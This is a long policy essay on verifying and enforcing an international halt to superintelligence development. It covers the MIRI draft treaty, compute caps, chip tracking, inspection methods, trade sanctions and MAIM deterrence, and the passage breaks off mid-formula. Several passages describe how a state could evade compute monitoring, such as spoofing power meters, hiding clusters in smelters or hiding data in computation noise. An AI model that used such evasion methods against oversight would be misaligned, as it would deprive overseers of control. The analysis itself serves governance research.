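One of the fullest draft agreements comes from MIRI, a Californian group that wants to halt the race to build superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt until superintelligence can be built safely, potentially for decades. They concede that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

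An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and its decisions would need the consent of both. Either country could also veto the decisions of a technical body that would coordinate inspections and keep the rules up to date.

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring throughout, and smaller runs would face no oversight. Companies could keep using their existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP.

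This cap is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about three times as much computing as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

For a training run between the two thresholds, inspectors from both countries would have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing. The developer would first have to give them its code and access to its training data. An official from either country could therefore block a run in the other, whether in Hangzhou or Tennessee. Neither country has agreed to anything like that before.

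Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Very few individuals own that many chips. Governments would have 120 days to list all such clusters, although Scher and colleagues expect the search for the smallest ones to take two years.

Under the MIRI draft, if one country suspected the other of hiding a data centre, it could ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and the suspected country would have a seat on it, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it, though no country has ever asked for one. The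 MIRI draft partly makes up for its weaker inspection rule by having each government run its own intelligence effort and forbidding either to interfere with the other's satellites.

### Why restrict research too?

A cap on FLOP becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that methods become about three times as efficient each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

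The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on methods for training one model across many scattered sites, since both would make cheating easier to hide. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Research is harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. That is less than half of what the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a secret team would eventually want a bigger cluster to test its ideas.

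Scher would rely mostly on people for evidence. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers can advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and place auditors in their companies. AI systems could also read a company's code and report only suspected violations. Scher acknowledges that a government could use the same powers against researchers it dislikes. The approach would also be less effective if AI systems took over most of the research, because a hidden project would then employ hardly anyone who could expose it.

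### Keeping monitored chips from misuse

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the checking of any compute limit into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. It compares eight proposals and finds that most of the attention has gone to chips already monitored.

Suppose Alibaba declares a data centre and reports that it only runs an existing chatbot there. To check that nobody is training a new model on the same chips, inspectors could look for clues in the traffic between them. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while a chatbot runs on small groups of chips that work separately. If the operator had to use slow cables between the groups, the chatbot would still run but large-scale training would be impractical. Scher and colleagues base this assessment on the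 algorithms of 2025. Some newer training is already harder to distinguish from running a chatbot, because the model spends much of the time writing answers for a grader to score.

Software can also recognise training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that such software has reached 95 percent accuracy in data centres whose operators weren't trying to fool it, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who were.

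A power meter is simpler, but it measures only total power draw. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes an operator who controls the chips' speed, idle states and number formats, which all affect how much computing can be done with a given amount of electricity. For example, an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. An operator could declare a 16-bit job, run it at 8 bits and use the hours saved for secret work, while the meter showed a busy data centre throughout. A meter also can't confirm that the declared job ran at all.

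Inspectors could check declared AI work by picking parts of it at random and running them again on hardware they trust. Exact matches are hard to get because the same AI computation can give slightly different results each time. A cheater could hide information in those differences.

The neatest solution would be a meter inside the chip. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of tiny security blocks on each chip count down an allowance of operations, and the chip needs a new licence when it runs out. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. But no working prototype exists. The H100 does have counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them.

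If none of these methods satisfied the inspectors, the MIRI draft would require the operator to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the task solvable partly because this option always exists. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats it as a last resort, since it would end the income from running existing models. ByteDance, for example, could have to close its chatbot Doubao, and a government facing such losses would be more tempted to leave the agreement.

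### Tracking new chips

Tracking new chips looks easier, because a handful of companies control the main steps in making them. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and treat broken ones as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally not receive any AI chips.

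Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system would be good enough today, because a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complicated to build. They leave aside the plan's weakest point, which is whether the United States and China would accept each other's inspectors. To count Huawei's chips, the United States would need inspectors inside SMIC's plants. Beijing sees those plants as its way to overcome American export controls, and would suspect the inspectors of looking for ways to tighten the controls.

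Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since Beijing would be very unlikely to accept it as an ordinary party. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan doesn't belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

### Finding hidden chips

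Tracking new AI chips does not cover the millions that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

It may be easy to identify a chip's owner but hard to find the chip. Epoch AI has located only about 15 percent of the chips. It looked for large, visible sites and relied on public sources, so American and Chinese intelligence agencies can presumably do much better. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner, and smugglers may have brought some of them into China.

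Cooling equipment is the main sign of a data centre in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and must shed the same amount of heat, so it needs large cooling towers, which look unusual beside a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal sites above roughly 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

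The 10 MW figure is only a rough guide. It comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer. His software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. An intelligence agency with sharper images might find smaller sites. Electricity records could also help, because a data centre draws almost the same power day and night. However, cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too.

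But the owners in Clymer's test were not trying to hide. A government might put its chips in an old aluminium smelter, which already has a heavy power supply, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every smelter. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could conceal a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide.

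Insiders may be the best hope of finding a secret data centre, since it would need builders, technicians and suppliers. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August 1995, Iraq admitted to parts of its biological weapons programme that it had hidden from UN inspectors. He went home six months later and was killed within days. Informants would need protection, and the MIRI draft would offer asylum to anyone who reported a secret data centre, along with their family.

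### What could a hidden site do?

A site near the limit of detection, with ten thousand H100s, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, while sixteen H100s would need about five years. These figures assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. Ten thousand chips would then perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ in 250,000 seconds. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and get 1.2 days for ten thousand chips and two years for sixteen.

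| Number of H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (the MIRI draft's cap) | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP (California's threshold) | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months |

The limit of 16 unmonitored chips suits the cap, since 16 chips would need five years to break it, and few cheats would wait that long for a model that would be out of date by then. The satellite detection limit is too high for the cap. A government with 9,000 hidden H100s, just too few for satellites to find reliably, could finish a banned run in a little over three days and more than a hundred in a year. Even a much smaller site would be enough, since the chips DeepSeek used to train V3 would draw only about 2 MW.

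A higher cap would be easier to check because spies and whistleblowers would have much longer to find the site. The same 9,000 chips would take more than ten months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and nearly nine years to reach 10²⁷, the cap in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. But developers could then lawfully train models hundreds of times larger than the MIRI draft would permit, and MIRI's purpose is to prevent such training.

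Better algorithms make any cap harder to enforce. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years. A model that takes 10,000 H100s three days to train now could then be trained in the same time on about 370, and a site that size could pass for part of an ordinary office building. Sixteen chips could train it in about ten weeks instead of five years. Negotiators could keep lowering the cap to compensate, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters. Restrictions on research are meant to slow these algorithmic improvements.

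### When inspection is itself a threat

A verification method can work technically and still be unacceptable. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom limit their weapons when an agreement could save both sides money. They find the usual answer, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. But those inspectors would also learn things that would help their own country in a war or an arms race.

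In their model, one state monitors another. If the monitored state reveals too little, it can cheat without much risk, so the other won't trust it. If it reveals too much, the monitoring state gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of openness avoids both problems. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

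Iraq is their clearest example. In the 1990s UN inspectors wanted access to Saddam's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom Washington was trying to overthrow. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it still had something to hide, but it had suspended its programmes by 1996.

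Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. Britain opposed the inspections those limits would have required, partly to hide how low its stocks were. The arms races they study make up almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented.

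AI looks like a hard case by their criteria. They expect trouble when a technology closely resembles civilian equipment and is kept in the same building as other secrets. The same AI chips can be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or plan military operations. Model weights also pose a problem that counting missiles doesn't, because an inspector who copied the weights would have the model itself.

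The two governments would also see the risks differently, because American companies are ahead and have more to lose from a leak. Beijing can learn much about American data centres from newspapers, building permits and lawsuits, so it needs inspectors less than Washington does.

### Checking without seeing everything

Cold War missile inspections are a partial precedent. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty had narrower inspections. At a missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged that they would catch enough.

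A neutral inspectorate could also keep each side's secrets from the other, if both trusted it. The IAEA does this for nuclear material. But the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN's inspections in Iraq to gather its own intelligence, and Chinese negotiators would surely bring that up.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would do for data centres roughly what the sensor did for missiles. It would sit on every cable connecting the chips to the outside world and turn each piece of data into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Anyone with the data can recompute the hash, but recovering the data from the hash is infeasible. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

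Later the inspectors would pick some hashes at random. The operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the work and check whether the work complied, without showing the inspectors the data. If an operator has falsified a fraction *p* of its records, the chance that *k* random checks include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, no matter how many records there were.

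Most such schemes need a processor that both governments trust, and neither is likely to trust one that the other has made. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem with optical splitters, simple components that divide a beam of light. A splitter would let the operator see every hash on its way to the inspectors and confirm that nothing else was being sent with it. The device would also randomise the timing of messages and some technical details in them, because an operator could use those to smuggle information out.

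So far the device is only a specification. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months, which is very little work by the standards of arms control. The device would stop the results of secret computing from leaving the data centre by cable, but it wouldn't prevent the computing itself. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up three terabytes and fits on a drive that someone could carry out in a pocket, so guards would have to search people at the door. The secure facility would be a separate project, and both governments would have to believe that it leaked nothing. The design doesn't cover undeclared chips.

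### Which methods are ready?

Governments could start with methods that need no new technology. Inspectors can visit a declared data centre and count the chips. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring as usable now, and Scher thinks whistleblower schemes, interviews and traditional intelligence gathering would be straightforward to set up. These methods can show where many of the chips are and who uses them, but they are much weaker evidence of what the chips are computing.

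The methods for checking compliance are mostly untested against a determined government. Ansari assessed twenty hardware methods and found that those a treaty would most need, including meters on chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, were the least developed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, covering the chips, the equipment around them and the people who work with them. Layering imperfect methods is sensible because a cheat who evaded one check might be caught by another. Ansari also argues that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as it shows when someone has tampered with it. Nuclear inspectors already rely on seals that work this way.

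Time may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Ansari cites an estimate that meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of at least five and a half years. If algorithms kept improving at the present rate, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall about 400-fold in that time. Scher and colleagues hope to shorten the wait by fitting monitoring equipment to existing chips. They think this could take one or two years, but only if governments already knew where the chips were.

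## How can rules be enforced on states that stay outside?

An AI treaty can't bind a country without its consent, and even perfect inspections would only show whether the parties were keeping the treaty. But the parties can agree on how to treat a country that stays outside, including what they will refuse to sell it and what they will offer it for joining.

The options for enforcement depend on which states stay outside. Suppose the United States and China agree to cap training runs and Kazakhstan refuses. Kazakhstan makes no advanced chips, so the two powers could limit it to very few. If every country joined except the United States or China, the holdout would have a large AI industry, nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. A country might also join, fill its data centres with chips while it was a member, and then leave.

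Smaller states would matter more over time. In 2025 Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, they expected the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years.

### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals such as CFCs restricted trade with countries that did not join. Under the original text of UNEP's *Article 4*, parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-parties. The parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those products from non-parties. The OECD described this use of trade restrictions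 as novel.

A country that stayed out could keep making cheap CFCs, but it would have fewer and fewer customers. India was planning to expand production and at first refused to join. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it signed in 1992 because its potential export market was shrinking and it would get help paying for the phase-out. Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* reports that only 46 countries ratified the protocol at first, though they included all the major producers. By 2009 every country had ratified it.

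The threat was believable because carrying it out cost the members little. Companies like DuPont had substitutes to sell, so they had no reason to mind a ban on cheap foreign CFCs.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has stricter trade rules for more dangerous chemicals. Its parties may never supply the most dangerous ones, such as sarin, to states outside the treaty. Since April 2000 they have also been barred from trading with those states in a second group, mostly weapons ingredients that have some commercial uses. They can still sell those states a third group, which industry uses in bulk, if the buyer's government certifies that the chemicals are not for weapons.

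These rules helped to bring in the United States. In early 1997 it had not yet ratified the convention, and American chemical companies warned that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. But joining required little change from the United States, which had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons.

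Losing trade has not persuaded governments to join the Chemical Weapons Convention when they had stronger reasons to stay out. Egypt links its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons. Israel has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and North Korea has done neither. All three remain legally free to hold chemical weapons but have given up some chemical imports.

Syria was also outside the treaty in August 2013, when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed on a disarmament plan with Russia, and Syria joined within weeks. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but hid part of its programme. In 2017 international investigators found that the Syrian government had used sarin again, and a month later Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. The United States and Russia had been able to bring a weak state into the treaty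 by acting together, but they could not make it comply once Russia was protecting it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may sell nuclear material and equipment to states outside the treaty only under inspection. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1992 they agreed to supply countries without recognised nuclear arsenals only if all their nuclear sites were open to inspectors.

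India lost access to most foreign reactors and fuel for about three decades, and its power stations ran short of uranium, but it still built a nuclear arsenal. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export rule. India can now buy foreign uranium without having joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or given up any warheads.

Pakistan's case was similar. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Pakistan bought parts through front companies. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but soon restored it because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Israel obtained its main reactor from France before the treaty existed and has faced very few penalties for staying out of it.

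North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and ran the reactor that made its plutonium while it was a member. It announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Security Council sanctions have made it poorer, but it has kept its weapons. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

Supplier controls made a nuclear bomb slower and more expensive to build. That probably discouraged governments that were ambivalent about having one, but the controls didn't stop determined governments, and exporters made exceptions for friendly governments they found useful. Controls on AI chips could easily have the same results.

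### Could an AI treaty enforce itself?

The economist Scott Barrett has studied why the Montreal Protocol worked when most environmental treaties don't. In *Environment and Statecraft*, he assumes that governments usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty has to change their incentives until cooperating benefits them. Such a treaty is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving, so none has to be forced to stay.

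Suppose joining costs a country *C* in lost production or research. The members pay it *P* for joining. If it stays out, it loses *T* multiplied by *s*, where *T* is the value of its foreign trade in the goods concerned and *s* is the share of that trade that is with members. Joining pays when

*P* + *sT* > *C*.

If *C* is 10, *P* is 4 and *T* is 10, a country gains by joining once members account for more than 60 percent of the trade. Outsiders do better by waiting until membership passes that point, after which each new member increases what the remaining outsiders lose by staying out. The Montreal Protocol reduced the risk of getting stuck below such a point by not taking effect until countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified. A country would gain by joining regardless of what others did only if *P* were larger than *C*, which would make the treaty very expensive.

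Kazakhstan fits this model well. If the United States and China were both members, *s* would be close to 1 for advanced chips, and *C* would be small because Kazakhstan has no frontier developer to restrain. For the United States, *C* includes the future earnings of its AI companies and a possible military advantage. If *C* were 100 and *T* were 30, cutting the United States off from all foreign chip trade would not be enough.

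*C* also depends on what leaders believe about the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a game-theory paper, models a race to superintelligence in which winning can do the winner more harm than good, and a "safe loss" is possible, where a rival wins but the loser remains safe. A government that expected to lose control of its own superintelligence would gain nothing by racing, so it might accept a moratorium out of self-interest. But a government that trusted its engineers to keep control would expect to gain a lot by winning, and the treaty would need to restrain that government too.

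Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Restrictions on AI chips would face both problems. Poorer countries would have reason to see a chip ban as a way for two rich powers to keep their lead, and countries that depend on American protection probably would not enforce a ban against the United States.

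### What the MIRI draft would do to outsiders

Most draft AI agreements contain few provisions on states that do not join. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only three would limit AI chip exports, and only the MIRI draft covers outsiders' access to cloud computing.

Under the MIRI draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that haven't joined. They would need permission to sell those countries even ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes the processors in modern phones. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use. Scher and colleagues suggest ending these rentals too if necessary.

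These measures could prevent Kazakhstan from building a frontier data centre. They would add less against China, because the United States already withholds the best chips and Chinese companies are still only months behind. The United States looks more exposed, since Nvidia depends on Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and Dutch lithography machines. But it's hard to imagine Taiwan and South Korea joining a boycott of the United States, because they rely on the American military and their chip factories need American equipment.

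A leading power outside the treaty could also protect weaker outsiders from sanctions. In 1935 the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia but left out oil, partly because the United States, which had never joined the League, could have supplied it.

If refusing chips didn't work, members could use economic sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII would let any party take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. The attacker would have to keep its action proportionate, say publicly what would make it stop, and not take territory. Other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards.

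The country under attack would have made no such promise. The UN Charter, which overrides other treaties, allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence could arrive too quickly for a state to wait, but many governments reject even narrower claims of pre-emptive self-defence. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, with American support. Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into a secret nuclear weapons programme.

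The draft has stricter rules for a party that wants to leave. It would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, export or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions. By comparison, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice.

A small country might comply with the draft's terms for withdrawal. The United States would have to dismantle most of the world's AI compute under Chinese supervision during the twelve-month notice period, while still sitting on the Executive Council, which can't act without its agreement. If it ignored the notice period and had a million H100s, it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the draft's cap, in about a month. China's remaining option under Article XII would be to attack the United States, a nuclear power.

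Scher and colleagues mention stronger precautions, such as installing switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or placing key data centres in third countries that could seize them. Either would make leaving an agreement much harder. But each government would have to give its main rival or a neutral host power over its AI industry, and neither government has shown any sign of wanting to do so.

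### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of restraint that could begin without a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each great power threatens to sabotage any rival's project that might lead to total dominance. If each expects the others to carry out the threat, none should start such a project.

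The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which a nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that under MAIM the sabotage comes before the rival succeeds. They think states would threaten this anyway, since none could trust a rival with superintelligence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, agree that MAIM may be the default. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to make it more stable by discussing red lines, agreeing on escalation steps and gradually adding inspections.

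Critics doubt that either side would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and American officials mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Officials could also miss a real bid, because satellites can't detect an important new algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 although they were already watching Chinese AI closely. The Modern War Institute at West Point also doubts that rivals would recognise the critical threshold in time.

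Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with almost no human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that waiting for this line means acting very late, and that a country could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. It also argues that the plan is circular, because a state would need inspections to know when the line had been crossed, but would get those inspections only by making credible threats about the line.

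Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections the step from automated research to superintelligence takes months or years, which would leave time to respond. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have not said which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair answer to the demand for precision, but it's less convincing about detection, because automated research in a laboratory, unlike a blackout, could show no outward sign.

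Another dispute is over whether sabotage would work at all. MIRI thinks it would mostly cause delay, because developers can restore a saved version of a model and move work to other chips. In war games that the MIRI author joined, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going.

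Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful. A determined country would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. This would achieve less than preventing superintelligence, but a slower race could give the two governments more time to negotiate.

The greatest worry is that sabotage would lead to war. If each side thinks the other is about to attack, it has a reason to attack first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the incentives with those of a nuclear standoff. A nuclear attacker gains *V* if its first strike works, which has probability π, and suffers damage *D* if it fails. With *I* as the cost of acting, the strike is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than

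*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *I* is 10, the odds are even and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth more than 120 to justify war. If *D* rises to 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,020, so a more destructive war is easier to deter. In the paper's model of an AI race, *D* doesn't affect the decision, so greater danger doesn't make either side more cautious. A country that holds back is no safer, because its rival may cause the same catastrophe.

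Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also judges MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence and finds that it lacks a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons unhelpful because MAIM depends on disrupting a project, not on retaliating afterwards. They attribute the risk of escalation to the AI race itself. They concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Even if the race is the source of the risk, an attack on a Chinese or American data centre would be no less dangerous.

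MAIM also depends on there being a large target to attack. Frontier training now needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in big, hot buildings, which Hendrycks and Khoja say would be hard to put underground. If developers could spread the work over many small sites, there would be no obvious target. According to AI Frontiers, the proposal's answer is that AI-assisted verification could help "in the far future". Those tools don't exist yet, and they may arrive after computing has dispersed.

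MIRI's alternative draws the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which foreign governments can observe. Both sides would then have to give up most frontier development, so the threat would enforce something very close to the MIRI draft.

### What could outsiders gain by joining?

Countries may also join a treaty for what it offers them. The MIRI draft would mainly offer members the ability to keep and buy AI chips for permitted uses, much as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can have nuclear power under inspection. The United Arab Emirates has already made a similar bargain. Its leading AI company, G42, removed Huawei equipment and sold Chinese investments to get American technology, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Access to chips can evidently persuade a rich country that can't make its own to accept commitments. Poorer countries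 would probably also need money for electricity and data centres, as developing countries needed money to switch to new refrigerants.

Members could share their models too. A country that joined might get cheap access to Claude or Kimi for its hospitals and schools, along with help adapting them to its languages. But companies sell access to almost anyone, so this offer would give countries little reason to join unless members withheld access from outsiders.

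Protection would be the most valuable offer for some governments. In 1976, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States warned that the purchase would endanger their alliance. In 1994, Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for written security assurances from countries including Russia, which invaded twenty years later. A small state would consider both cases before trusting a promise that nobody would use advanced AI against it.

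No one stronger can protect the leaders, so they would have to reassure each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the fear that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival might tempt that country into a preventive war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and reassurance to threats of such a war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the United States more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. A country confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack and less to fear from signing a treaty that the rival might break.

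### Open weights and relocation

Outsiders would keep any open-weight models they had already downloaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fit in the memory of about 40 H100s, which almost any government could obtain. Training a successor from scratch would take thousands of chips, but improving an old model takes far fewer. An outsider with 1,000 H100s would need about three days to reach the MIRI draft's limit for retraining existing models.

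Old models would stop getting much better if nobody had the chips to improve them, but new releases would be a bigger problem. A Montreal-style trade ban works because customs officers can stop goods like refrigerators at the border, which they can't do with files. If China stayed outside and Moonshot kept publishing better models, every other outsider would have them for free, as would anyone in a member country who was willing to break the law, so the offer of shared models would be worth almost nothing.

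Developers might also move. After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world total fell from 46 percent in April to zero in July. Kazakhstan's share rose to 18 percent by August as miners shipped their machines there. By the following January, illegal mining in China made up about a fifth of the world total.

AI companies would find such a move harder under the MIRI draft, because they would need approval to ship their chips, and members would normally refuse transfers to outsiders. A company could still send its researchers abroad with the model weights on a drive. Members could make it a crime for their citizens to do forbidden work anywhere in the world, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires for chemical weapons. Researchers who moved to Kazakhstan would have few chips. If the United States stayed outside, researchers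 who moved there would have access to more chips than anywhere else, and a cap in Britain might just move Google DeepMind's London researchers to California.

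## When would an agreement between the United States and China hold?

No outside power could make the United States or China keep a limit on AI development, so an agreement would hold only while both preferred keeping the limit to breaking it. Each government's preference would depend on how dangerous it thought AI was and whether it could catch the other cheating in time to respond. Many Americans doubt that China would stop at all, and think American restraint would give China the lead.

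### Does restraint hand China the lead?

Some companies have profited from this argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Palantir and Scale AI won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively as the idea of a race took hold. Their profit doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument's strength depends on the size of the lead, which has shrunk a lot.

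In June 2023 Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, argued in *Foreign Affairs* with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding that fears of China overtaking the United States were overblown. They put Chinese language models two or three years behind and thought censorship, chip controls and reliance on American research would hold them back. The American lead is now probably three to nine months, which fits the guess by Scher and colleagues that an American pause would gain about six months. Censorship didn't stop Moonshot, although Chinese developers are still short of chips and still learn a great deal from American ones. With a lead of two or three years, the United States could have stayed ahead under almost any rule Congress was likely to pass. The present lead is long enough for safety testing but not for a two-year American pause.

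A pause could last somewhat longer than the lead itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models a follower that advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it gets closer.

With steady research, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ months,

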